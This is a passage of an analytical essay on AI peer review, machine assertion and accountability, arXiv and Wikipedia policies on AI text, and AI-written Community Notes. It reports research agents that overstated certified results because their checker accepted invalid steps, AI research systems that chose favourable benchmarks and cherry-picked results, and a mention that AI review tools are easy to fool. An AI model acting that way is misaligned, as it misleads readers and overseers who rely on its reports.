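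If 10% of the claims were false instead of 1%, the same checker would raise 1,250 flags, and 64% of them would be right. A flag is therefore more likely to be right when the authors are careless.

The wrong-flag percentages in SKEPTHICAL's test cannot replace the 5% in this calculation, because they are shares of the flags a system raised, while the 5% is a share of the true claims it examined. A system that raises few flags can do well on one measure without having checked much.

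### Reviewers who miss the same errors

Using two AI reviewers helps only if the second catches errors that the first misses. Suppose each misses 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If the misses are correlated, the share is larger. For miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation of r,

both miss = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

With m₁ = m₂ = 0.4 and r = 0.5, this is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.28. The second reviewer then reduces the share of missed errors from 40% to 28%. Without the correlation, the share would fall to 16%, so the correlation removes half the benefit.

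Zubeldia and colleagues measured such correlations on the astrophysics papers and found values from 0.2 to 0.54 between pairs of reviewing approaches. SKEPTHICAL missed 29% of the errors and Claude Code with the long prompt missed 39%, with a correlation of 0.27 between their misses. By the formula, about 17% of the errors escaped both systems, compared with 11% if their misses had been independent. For errors in citations and numbers, the correlation was close to zero, probably because the two systems checked these in different ways. Combining other reviewers may help much less. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine AI judges shared so many mistakes that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

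A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If two checkers like the one in the earlier example make independent mistakes and a flag from either counts, they find 96 of the 100 false claims but also flag 965 true ones, so only 9% of the flagged claims are false.

A reviewer can also share blind spots with the author. Gusev and Bernal Neira let groups of AI agents do theoretical research for several weeks with almost no scientific guidance. The agents wrote software for a class of optimisation problems and at first reported certified results for 269 of 289 test models. An agent later audited the work and found that the agents' checking program had accepted invalid steps, and the final count was 203. The case shows that agents can catch serious mistakes made by other agents, but also that a first round of automatic checking can miss them.

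### What editors gain and what they risk

Speed and coverage are the clearest benefits. AAAI's system reviewed every paper within a day, which no committee could do. AI reviewers also seem more consistent, at least in form. In the study by Chen and colleagues, quality scores varied about a quarter as much among AI reviews as among human ones. Human reviewers also set a modest standard for comparison. In controlled trials cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, they found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses planted in a manuscript. AI can also do checks that people rarely have time for. In another study cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, an agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of them.

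However, consistency is a drawback when one system reviews every paper at a conference, because it can miss the same kind of error in all of them. Different reviewers overlook different things, so the kind of error missed in one paper may be caught in the next. Zubeldia and colleagues warn that reviewing could come to depend on a few AI companies, and that editors may trust a system in areas where it is weak because it does well in others.

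AI reviewers may also favour AI-written text. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite research in which models rated their own output more highly. The AI judges in SKEPTHICAL's test showed no measurable preference for reviews by models from their own company, but they only had to decide whether a review had found a particular error. Favouritism is probably a greater danger when a model judges something vaguer, such as a paper's overall quality.

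Authors will also adapt to AI reviewers, since anyone can submit a paper to SKEPTHICAL and revise it until the system finds no more problems. Much of this would be useful, because authors would fix real mistakes before anyone else had to read them. But an editor could then learn less from a clean report, because any remaining errors would be ones the system cannot detect. Authors may also learn to write in whatever style the system rates highly, whether or not it helps human readers. Some people will try to mislead the reviewer, which is easier than it should be, according to the Science News article *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026).

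For now, the case for AI review is much stronger when the system points a person to a specific passage and explains what is wrong with it. The person can verify the complaint quickly, and a false alarm wastes a few minutes. The case is weakest when the system returns a score or a clean report, because the editor would have to review the paper herself to find out whether the system was right.

### Publishing an error rate for AI review

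Gusev and Bernal Neira propose measuring how far AI reviewers can be trusted. Experts would check a random sample of the claims that AI reviewers had accepted, publish the error rate and repeat the audit whenever the models change. A field could then accept some kinds of results on AI review alone, as long as audits showed that AI judged them no worse than people did. The method suits high volumes because the sample size needed hardly grows with the number of claims.

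However, readers can learn little about the reviewer from the error rate among accepted claims unless they also know how many claims were false beforehand. In the earlier example, only 20 (0.2%) of the 9,425 claims the checker leaves unflagged are false, but 99% of all the claims were true before the check.

The sample would also have to be large. If experts check 300 of those accepted claims, they have a 53% chance of finding no errors. That chance would be 20% if the checker had caught only half of the false claims, and 4% if it had caught none. Finding no errors in 300 claims would therefore be reasonable evidence that the checker catches some false claims, but it would not be enough to distinguish a good checker from a mediocre one.

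Planting known errors, as the benchmarks do, measures detection more directly. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors, auditors know its detection rate for errors of that kind to within about eight percentage points. They could also check a random sample of accepted claims to find real errors unlike the planted ones. They would need to check some of the claims the reviewer flags too, because a reviewer could let few errors through by rejecting almost everything.

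A single published detection rate would hide large differences between fields. GPT-5.5 with the long prompt found 18% of citation errors in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning. Checking 300 claims of each of four kinds in ten fields would mean 12,000 checks, or 3,000 hours at 15 minutes each, and the work would have to be repeated for every new model. That is a lot for one journal but manageable for a group of publishers or funders, and the workload would not increase if submissions doubled.

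The experts can miss false claims too, which would make the published rate too low. They need more time per claim than ordinary reviewers get, and some claims should go to two experts working separately. Experts often disagree on judgements such as whether a result is important, and there is no established answer to check them against. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest comparing those judgements with later outcomes, such as whether other researchers used or replicated the result. That could take years, and by then the publisher would probably be using a different model.

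## Who answers for what a machine asserts

Readers trust claims that reviewers never checked partly because the author would suffer if the claims proved false. If a language model wrote the paper and nobody read it before publication, it may be unclear whether anyone asserted the claims at all, or who should suffer for a false one.

### Asserting as a commitment

People can say a sentence without asserting it, for example to test a microphone. *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (Shapiro, 2018) discusses the view that a speaker asserts a claim by committing herself to its truth under the rules of a social practice. Philosophers disagree about what this commitment consists of.

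Charles Peirce, writing in the early 1900s, emphasised the blame that a speaker risks by making a false assertion. He modelled assertion on the affidavit, a statement sworn before a magistrate that brings punishment if it is false. In ordinary conversation, the speaker stakes her reputation instead. This helps explain why listeners can reasonably believe a claim they have not checked, since a speaker without good grounds would not normally take that risk.

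Robert Brandom, a more recent American philosopher, holds that a speaker who asserts something must respond to a reasonable challenge by giving reasons, showing that the challenge fails, or withdrawing the claim. In return, listeners may repeat the claim and refer challengers back to the speaker. Shapiro prefers this version because accepting a penalty does not by itself oblige anyone to give reasons. For example, a detective who promises to eat his hat if Smith is innocent can still refuse to explain himself and tell people to wait and see.

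A chatbot can take on one part of the commitment without the other. It can give reasons for an answer and withdraw it when the user objects, which is much of what Brandom requires, but it faces no penalty for being wrong. A user therefore learns less when a chatbot stands by its answer than when a doctor does.

### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for making assertions. A speaker's outputs must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement because its function is to produce likely words. Further training for correctness may fix that, but in their view the model still fails the second.

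Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, explain that sanctioning on this account requires people to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to this, and the loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. Users can track how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings may make it sensitive to their judgement. But Butlin and Viebahn see no sense in which a low rating is bad for a system without interests of its own. They compare such a system to a thermometer with a feedback button that recalibrates itself after enough complaints, and so responds to criticism without being punished.

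They do not say exactly what it means to have interests, but they suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something. For checking claims, it is enough that a system has no reason to take care if a penalty does not matter to it. Developers can retrain the system to be more accurate, but then they are the ones who need a reason to act.

Others give different reasons for denying that chatbots make assertions. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that a cooperative speaker respects her listener, meaning that she takes the listener's goals into account and acts accordingly. Anyone who shows such respect in a joint activity deserves it in return. Almotahari holds that people owe language models no such respect, and concludes that the models cannot be showing it and that their outputs do not pass on knowledge the way assertions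 do. A critic could reply that a machine might reliably serve a listener's goals without deserving respect in return. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models cannot learn causal relations and therefore cannot understand other minds, which he thinks speech acts require.

Williams and Bayne treat chatbots as borderline asserters, which they call proto-asserters. Informing people is part of a chatbot's purpose, and chatbots behave differently when they state a fact, ask a question or tell a story. Researchers have also found patterns of activity inside some models that track whether a statement is true, and changing those patterns made the models treat false statements as true. Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to a toddler who says "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She is on the way to asserting, but she may not fully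 understand her words or care about her reputation for accuracy.

This describes chatbots well, but it does not settle who should answer for a mistake. An adult who repeats the toddler's claim has to answer for it himself, however close she came to asserting it. Redefining assertion would not help either. Cappelen and Dever suggest in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) that philosophers could find a less human-centred notion that fits machines. People could then say that chatbots assert things, but a penalty would still mean nothing to a chatbot.

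### Asserting through a machine

Perhaps a person or company asserts things through the machine. Williams and Bayne trace this idea to Philip Nickel, who imagined a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The request is the father's, even though his daughter speaks it. In a case from Green and Michel, a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department has endorsed the system's outputs in advance, so it is clear that the department is fining the driver.

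A general-purpose chatbot usually has nobody in the father's position, because no one at the company decided what to tell a particular user and the user did not know the answer beforehand. Williams and Bayne add that a proxy with real freedom to choose what to say seems to make its own assertions about what its principal believes, which again raises the question of whether a machine can assert.

Löhr concludes in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that nobody can answer for some machine statements. A responsibility gap arises when people would normally hold someone responsible for an event, but no suitable person could have foreseen or controlled it. Matthias, who drew attention to such gaps in 2004, imagined a self-adjusting lift that strands an executive and makes him miss an important meeting.

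Löhr gives the example of a home assistant that learns from its owner. If the assistant falsely says the sun is shining, he thinks it would be wrong to blame Amazon, which sold a device that makes mistakes while it learns. Amazon would have to answer for a defective product or for racist remarks, but not for each ordinary statement. Yet an assertion creates a duty to a particular listener, and when it is false, someone seems to owe that listener an apology or an excuse. Löhr would rather widen the notion of responsibility to include some chatbots than deny that they speak.

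The gap looks much smaller across a whole stream of answers. An operator cannot foresee which answer will be wrong, but it can measure how often answers are wrong. It also decides what warnings users see and whether to release the system. Löhr's argument is strongest for a device that keeps changing after the sale, and weaker for a service whose operator approves every update. He also accepts that a new law could close a gap by assigning responsibility to someone.

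Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. They also warn against holding people responsible for claims they never asserted.

The online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that readers want to question an author, trace a claim back to whoever first vouched for it and remember who was wrong, and that machine-written text lets them do none of these. It adds that even if the model had a mind, the text would not be the testimony of the person who posted it. The essay concedes that this objection weakens as the person rewrites the text. Someone who checks every claim and stands by it has arguably given testimony without changing a word, though according to the essay, anyone who had done that much work would probably change the text.

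People also learn from things that do not testify. Almotahari suggests that language models might be like reliable clocks. People trust a clock because it has been accurate, so someone who trusts a chatbot in the same way needs to know how often it is right about questions like hers.

### A wrong dose, an unread brief and an unsupervised agent

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller. On Butlin and Viebahn's view, the chatbot asserted nothing, and the patient relied on a faulty instrument. On Williams and Bayne's view, it came close to asserting the dose. It may apologise, but that does not help her. Löhr could say that someone owes her an explanation, but that neither the chatbot nor the company is the right party to give it. Sparrow and Flenady's view implies that she had no good reason to believe the answer unless somebody took responsibility for it,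 which is a harsh conclusion if she assumed that somebody had.

The proxy view applies clearly if a hospital uses the chatbot to advise its patients, because the hospital is then in the same position as the police department. The company behind a general chatbot could say that it never vouched for this answer. But people don't have to decide whether the company asserted the answer to blame it for releasing a system that it knew would sometimes get doses wrong.

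A lawyer who files a machine-written brief without reading it is a much easier case. By signing, she accepts liability for its contents and undertakes to defend the precedents it cites or withdraw them. It does not matter whether the model asserted anything, and there is no responsibility gap, since she could have read the brief. On the essay on testimony's account, the brief would not express her thinking, but this is a criticism of her conduct, not an excuse. Sparrow and Flenady's warning could be used to defend a junior colleague whose name went on the brief without her knowledge, but not the lawyer who signed it.

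Suppose a researcher leaves an agent to work for a week and it posts a paper that nobody has read. If the paper carries her name with her permission, she is in much the same position as the lawyer, although she may be unable to explain the results even after reading them. If it comes from an untraceable account, readers have no one to question or penalise. The proxy view fits poorly in either case, because the researcher does not know what the paper claims, whereas the father knew what his daughter would ask for. Löhr's gap is most plausible here, though the researcher could foresee that an unsupervised agent would make mistakes.

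Journals largely avoid the problem by requiring a human author. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) reports that the main bodies setting publishing standards excluded AI from authorship in 2023. It also mentions a Stanford conference that, as an experiment, requires papers to list an AI system as first author.

### Whether records can replace accountability

Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, argues that research agents need a different kind of check from human scientists. Scientists cannot read a colleague's reasoning from her brain, just as they cannot read a model's from its network. According to Mo, they still accept her explanations because she loses her reputation if she keeps giving unreliable ones, the community can exclude her for misconduct, and others can ask her follow-up questions. An agent has no reputation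 to protect, and nobody can sanction it. It can answer questions, but its answers may not reflect how it reached a result.

Mo concludes that observable workflows must replace social accountability. Research software would automatically record each prompt, output and decision, and link every conclusion to the data behind it. If a dataset changed, the software would flag everything that depended on it. An agent could explore freely but would have to stop at set points, such as after a certain number of experiments, until a person had reviewed its work. Automatic checks would cover routine matters such as consistency, people would inspect random samples and flagged items, and important claims would get a full review. Standards would specify which person must verify each AI contribution.

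The best evidence for this proposal is a study by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, which Mo cites. They examined two AI systems that carry out research and write papers, and found faults such as choosing favourable benchmarks and selecting results after the fact. These faults were easy to miss in the finished papers, and the researchers needed the logs and code to detect them.

But records cannot fully replace accountability. Reputation influences authors before publication and takes none of the reader's time, while a log has no effect until someone examines it. Mo describes an agent that tries 10,000 configurations overnight, and its log could be much longer than the paper. She rejects leaving verification to AI because someone would then have to verify the verifier. But people can estimate an AI checker's error rate from a sample without repeating all its work, which weakens her objection.

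*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (2026) similarly proposes that, in public debate, machine outputs should come with grounds people can challenge instead of just a confidence score. Grounds and logs make errors easier to find, but neither determines who bears the consequences. Logs are more useful as evidence against a person, since an investigator can see which checks that person skipped. Mo's guiding principle that AI may contribute but humans remain accountable allows this use.

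### Penalising whoever releases the text

The agent's lack of a reputation matters less if humans remain accountable, because the person or company that releases its work has a reputation, and usually money, to lose.

Companies can, however, pass responsibility to their users. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) examines the terms of Cursor, an AI programming tool, as they stood in August 2026, and finds that they make users responsible for evaluating the tool's suggestions. But Cursor also offers a product that evaluates code changes for users, against criteria they set once, and records the result as an approval. On an ordinary reading of the contract, users stay responsible even when they delegate the evaluation. A user may therefore have to answer for thousands of approvals she never looked at. A penalty could still make her more careful about what she delegates, but only if she has a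 realistic chance of being penalised.

Suppose a share e of an author's claims are false, and other people check a share c of them at random and recognise every false claim they check. The chance that they catch at least one false claim among n is

1 − (1 − ec)ⁿ

If 5% of the claims are false and people check 1%, each claim has a 0.05% chance of being both false and checked. An author who makes ten claims then has a 0.5% chance of getting caught at least once, and one who makes 1,000 has a 39% chance. The table also shows the results if the author reduces her error rate to 1%.

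| Claims by one author | Chance of getting caught, 5% false | Chance of getting caught, 1% false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 63% |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Careless authors who publish many claims under one name are therefore more likely to be caught. But this alone does not give them more reason to check each claim. Suppose the penalty is a ban. An author who publishes 1,000 claims and cuts her error rate from 5% to 1% lowers her risk of a ban by 30 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for an author who publishes ten. That is 0.03 points per claim for the first author and 0.04 for the second. The first has a stronger reason to take care if she would lose more from a ban, or if one precaution improves all her claims. Both are often true of machine-written text. A company with millions of users has a lot to lose, and a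 better prompt or an automatic reference check can improve every document it releases.

When authors each make 100,000 claims, a careful one is almost as likely as a careless one to be caught in an error, so a ban for a single error no longer rewards care. To reward it, a penalty for the operator of a large chatbot would have to depend on the number or rate of errors.

The calculation also assumes that coverage stays at 1%, which is reasonable if one author writes much more while everyone else writes the same amount. But if all authors write 100 times as much and checkers have no more time, coverage falls to 0.01%. The author of 1,000 claims then has a 0.5% chance of getting caught, the same as she had with ten claims.

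Authors can also escape penalties by changing names. Someone who publishes 1,000 claims has a 39% chance that checkers catch at least one false claim, whether she uses one account or 100. If each detection closes one account, she loses everything when she is caught with a single account. With 100 accounts, she loses an average of half an account, or five claims' worth of output. Penalties therefore work best on parties who cannot easily start again under another name, such as a licensed doctor or an established company.

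### Penalties in court and on arXiv

Courts are well placed to punish unchecked text. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, as far as she could tell after reasonable inquiry. The opposing side also has a strong reason to look up the cases she cites. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had kept defending the decisions after the court questioned whether they existed. In Brandom's terms, they had neither given reasons for their claims nor withdrawn them.

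The preprint server arXiv received a record of more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026. In May, it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit machine-written text with obvious faults. According to *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026), a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check the text, such as an invented reference or a leftover remark from the model offering to make changes. After the year, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept the author's papers before arXiv will post them.

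Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, said that evidence such as an invented reference "means we can't trust anything in the paper". This inference is reasonable if an author who did not read the text could have let through other errors too. It also makes the rule easy to apply, because a moderator only needs to find one invented reference and does not have to judge the science.

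The research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban consistently. He says the study of invented references by Zhao and colleagues implies that thousands of offending manuscripts will reach arXiv each year. Staff would have to decide each case and respond to appeals. If they pursue only a few, authors will have little reason to change. The calculation above supports his view. If arXiv acted on only one detected error in ten, the chance of a ban for an author who makes 1,000 claims would fall from 39% to 5%.

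Anna Abalkina, who studies paper mills, welcomes the ban because research has many rules but few ways to enforce them. She sees paper mills as its main target. But a paper sold by a mill carries the buyer's name, so the ban applies to the buyer, and the mill can sell its next paper to someone else. The ban is more likely to deter a careless researcher who expects to use arXiv for the rest of her career.

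Mass penalties are possible when violations are easy to prove. ICML could penalise hundreds of reviewers for breaking its AI rules because software could search every review for phrases the conference had planted. A program could likewise look up every reference in a new arXiv submission, and staff would then only have to examine the references it could not find.

### Disclosure of AI use

Many journals also ask authors to disclose AI use. In a study later published in *PNAS*, He and Bu classified the AI policies of 5,114 journals in January 2025. They found that 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI use, and two allowed it without disclosure. They found no policy for the other 1,529. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

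Very few authors disclose their use of AI. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76, or 0.1%, that reported using AI for writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but by then the estimated share of AI-written content was about 40 times as high. AI use grew at about the same rate in journals with and without AI policies. Two thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use came from journals with a policy, but since about 70% of journals have one, this is little evidence that policies encourage disclosure.

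These figures probably overstate how many authors broke the rules. He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgements sections, so they would have missed disclosures that a few journals collect in cover letters or submission forms. Their method estimates AI use across groups of papers and cannot distinguish light polishing from writing whole passages. Some journals exempt "light editing" from disclosure without clearly defining it, as the critic Glynn complained to Bradford of *The Scientist*. Some policies may also have been too new to affect papers already on their way to publication.

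Even so, authors have an incentive not to disclose AI use. He and Bu suggest that they keep quiet because they fear stricter review or damage to their reputations. Those who say nothing will rarely get caught, because even a good detector cannot prove who wrote a particular paper. Penalties for invented references avoid this problem, because anyone can look up a reference, and the author has to answer for it whether or not she admits that a machine wrote it.

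## Correction by the public after publication

Public scrutiny depends on someone reading a claim, suspecting it, finding a way to check it, and then reporting or correcting it. Even an invented reference, which anyone can look up, stays in print until someone checks it. The correction also has to reach the people who saw the error.

Suppose 5% of readers suspect a certain false claim, a fifth of those manage to check it, and a tenth of those who check it take the trouble to correct it. One reader in 1,000 then corrects the claim, and the chance that at least one of R readers does so is

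1 − 0.999ᴿ

That is 1% for ten readers, 63% for 1,000, and nearly 100% for 10,000. By this calculation, the open-source programmers' saying that "with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" holds for a page with 10,000 readers.

Machines can increase the number of pages without increasing the number of readers, so each page is read less often. If the same 10,000 readings are spread evenly over 100 pages, the chance that someone corrects an error on any one page is below 10%. The other steps get harder too. Readers have less reason to suspect fluent text, and it takes them longer to discover that a source is irrelevant than to notice that one is missing. The volunteers who handle reports have more of them to read. By the time they act, most of the audience may have already read the page, and nobody tells those readers about the correction.

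### Answers with a single reader

Private chatbot answers escape public correction almost entirely. Suppose 10,000 people receive the same wrong answer in separate conversations. If the answer were on a public web page, about 1,000 of them would typically read it before someone corrected it, and the rest would read the corrected version. In private conversations, all 10,000 read the wrong answer. About ten notice the error and complain, but only the operator can discover that their complaints concern the same mistake, and the other users never hear of it. Auditors partly compensate for this by asking chatbots their own questions, but they cannot see what users asked.

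Some exchanges with chatbots happen in public. On X (formerly Twitter), users reply to a doubtful post with "@grok is this true?", and the company's chatbot answers where others can object. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), X also treats such questions as a sign that the post may need a correction. Asking the same question in a private chat does not alert anyone else to a possible error.

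### Wikipedia

Wikipedia publishes edits immediately and relies on volunteers to catch problems afterward. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that AI had helped create about 5% of 3,000 new English-language articles from August 2024. Editors usually discuss a doubtful article for about a week before an administrator deletes it, while a chatbot can write another in a minute. In August 2025, they therefore let administrators delete some AI-written articles immediately. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the concern behind the rule, that people could generate bogus text faster than editors can remove it.

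Wikipedia administrators can immediately delete an article that shows signs that nobody read it before posting. Slashdot's summary mentions leftover chatbot phrases such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", references to papers that do not exist, and references to unrelated work, such as beetle research in an article on computer science. An administrator can confirm most of these in a minute or two. But an article will pass if its author deletes the chatbot's remarks and cites real, roughly relevant papers, even if the papers do not support the text. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how Wiki Education, a charity that trains new editors, spot-checked their work, mainly to see whether the cited sources existed. The charity has since warned that the sources cited in AI text often do not support it.

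By early 2026, more and more administrative reports on Wikipedia concerned language models, and "editors were being overwhelmed", according to an explanation quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. On 20 March, the editors accepted a stricter guideline. The old one had only forbidden generating new articles from scratch, as Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The new one, *Writing articles with large language models*, also forbids using a model to generate or rewrite text in existing articles. Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, provided they review the changes and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia.

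Enforcement still requires someone to notice the text, and software now helps with this. Since December 2025, one filter has looked for edits that may be AI-generated, and since September 2026, another has looked for citations that may come from AI tools. On 24 September, the English site's editing software also began to warn people who paste in text with hidden traces of a chatbot.

The biggest change is that the work of checking can now fall on whoever wants to keep the text. Once editors establish that a user has a history of AI use, Wikipedia's page *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* lets any editor undo that user's changes to existing articles without reviewing them. Anyone who wants to restore the text must first do the work its author skipped, which may include checking that the sources are reliable and support the content. Some accurate text will be lost, but this is usually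 tolerable for an encyclopedia because a missing paragraph misleads nobody and another editor can write it again.

### How a Community Note earns its place

X leaves a misleading post up and adds a correction beneath it. Volunteers write these corrections, called Community Notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

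The algorithm scores the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and explains each one as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm learns all of these numbers from the ratings alone, with no data on raters' politics, but the viewpoint it infers corresponds closely to left and right. Suppose the overall average is 0.5, no rater is unusually lenient, and viewpoints are +1 on the right and −1 on the left. If 90 right-leaning raters give a note 1 and ten left-leaning raters give it 0, a slant of 0.5 explains every rating. The note's helpfulness is then 0, and X does not display it, even though 90% of raters approved it. If both sides give it 1, slant cannot explain the agreement, so the note's helpfulness rises to 0.5. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) adds that the algorithm pulls a note's helpfulness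 towards zero when there are few ratings. In practice, a note needs at least ten ratings before X will display it.

Correction through X's Community Notes takes time. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts and found a median of 10.4 hours from a post to its first note, and another 7.2 hours until raters reached a verdict. *Better with Experience* (2026) found somewhat shorter waits for a first note on health posts, between 6.1 and 7.1 hours, and about the same wait for a verdict. The review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that, across subjects, X takes 15 hours on average to display a note, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience.

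Notes do much less to limit a post's spread when they appear late. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) compared how posts with notes spread with estimates of how they would have spread without them. Notes that appeared within 12 hours prevented an average of 673 reposts, while those that appeared after 47 hours prevented about two, an effect indistinguishable from zero. The posts that got quick notes may have differed in other ways, such as being more popular. Late notes may even have revived old posts, since views and replies grew after the notes appeared.

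### AI note writers

In September 2025, X began letting developers connect programs that write Community Notes, while people continued to do all the rating. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this arrangement and argued that human writers would probably remain better at breaking news, niche subjects and posts whose meaning depends on how readers interpret them.

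On X, a new AI note writer must first submit 50 trial notes, which software checks for working links, abuse and opinionated wording. After that, the number of notes it can submit each day depends on its record. X subtracts the number of notes rated unhelpful from the number rated helpful and divides by the total, leaving out notes that few people have seen. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. By a similar calculation, human notes would score about 1.4%.

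AI programs quickly took over much of the writing of Community Notes on X. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a seven-month study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, counted 93 AI notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. By June, one program, the Community Writer, was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. The Community Notes team at SpaceXAI, which runs X, built the program and wrote the paper that reports these figures. Over the year to September 2026, the number of notes displayed per day rose by 86%.

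Miller and colleagues describe this as an addition to what people write. But if the Community Writer still had its 52% share in September, the number of displayed notes from everyone else had fallen by about 11% over the year. Among posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note, liked it and decided not to write their own. Perhaps nobody else would have written one anyway, or some regular writers had given up. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reports that the number of contributors worldwide was already falling in 2025, when there were still few AI notes, so AI cannot explain all of the decline in participation.

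AI has shortened the wait for a first note more than the wait for a verdict. When the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer proposed its note first 60% of the time. But in R Street's data, AI notes then took a median of 6.0 hours to receive a verdict, about the same as the 6.3 hours for human notes.

The two main studies of quality seem to disagree. R Street found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months, and X displayed 13.1% of its notes compared with 18.0% of human notes on the same posts. The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. AI writers can only write about posts that enough users have flagged, while people can write about anything, including obscure spam that few raters will see. On the flagged posts that Li and Bakker studied, human notes were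 displayed twice as often as human notes in R Street's data. Their AI notes also tended to arrive later than the human ones and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes.

To remove the effect of timing, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. When the same person rated both kinds of note, 71% of comparisons were ties, and the AI note was rated higher only a little more often than the human one. In a separate analysis of all the ratings, left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all preferred the AI notes on average.

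A helpful note is also not necessarily true. People who criticised a note marked it as incorrect about equally often whether a person or the AI had written it. Raters called the AI notes unnecessary more often, and this difference was much clearer. R Street gives the example of a note that correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Raters had marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times, and R Street estimates that these ratings took volunteers about 6,900 hours, at a minute and a half each.

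Community Notes is now limited mainly by the supply of ratings. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of notes submitted rose by 59% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. The total number of ratings therefore rose by only about 3%. The Community Writer reduces the number of ratings it needs by predicting which posts are likely to earn a displayed note, and by deleting its own notes when a few early ratings suggest they will fail. In June, its notes received 22% of all ratings. However, it learns what to write from past ratings, so it has little protection against errors that raters tend to miss.

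Relying on a few writers adds to this risk. An earlier analysis in the Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes displayed each day. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% in the first three weeks of May 2026. If the models behind them misread the same source, the same mistake could appear under many posts, with fewer human writers to propose a better note.

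### Where readers look

Community Notes gives some support to the idea that many readers will find an error. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) examined the replies under posts that later received a displayed note. The first fact-checking reply typically arrived after six minutes, compared with 9.7 hours for the first note. Nearly all of the delay therefore came after readers had found the problem.

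Some posts received far more fact-checking replies than others. By the time a first note would typically appear, posts that eventually displayed a note had received an average of 70 such replies, while posts whose proposed notes never won enough support had received 13. Even a comparison group with no notes and no requests for them averaged about 950 replies of all kinds per post, so the study provides little evidence about posts that hardly anyone reads.

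Those posts are also unlikely to get a verdict from the rating system. In *Beyond the Crowd*, 87.9% of health notes never received enough votes for one. The Community Writer skips many obscure posts because they are unlikely to attract ten ratings. Skipping them is sensible when attention is scarce, since an error seen by a million people usually does more harm than one seen by fifty. But it offers no protection against someone who has a machine write 20,000 versions of a false story and shows each to fifty people, which also adds up to a million readings.

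### Invented flaws in curl

Open-source software depends on outsiders to read the code and report flaws that an attacker could use. For example, curl, a program founded and led by Daniel Stenberg, transfers data between computers. His *curl up 2026 summary* gives the project's rough count of perhaps thirty billion installations. In 2024, a team of seven handled curl's security reports. They have to take every report seriously because a real flaw could expose a large part of the internet. A language model can describe a convincing flaw in code that works correctly, and a maintainer then has to trace the code and try to reproduce the problem before dismissing it.

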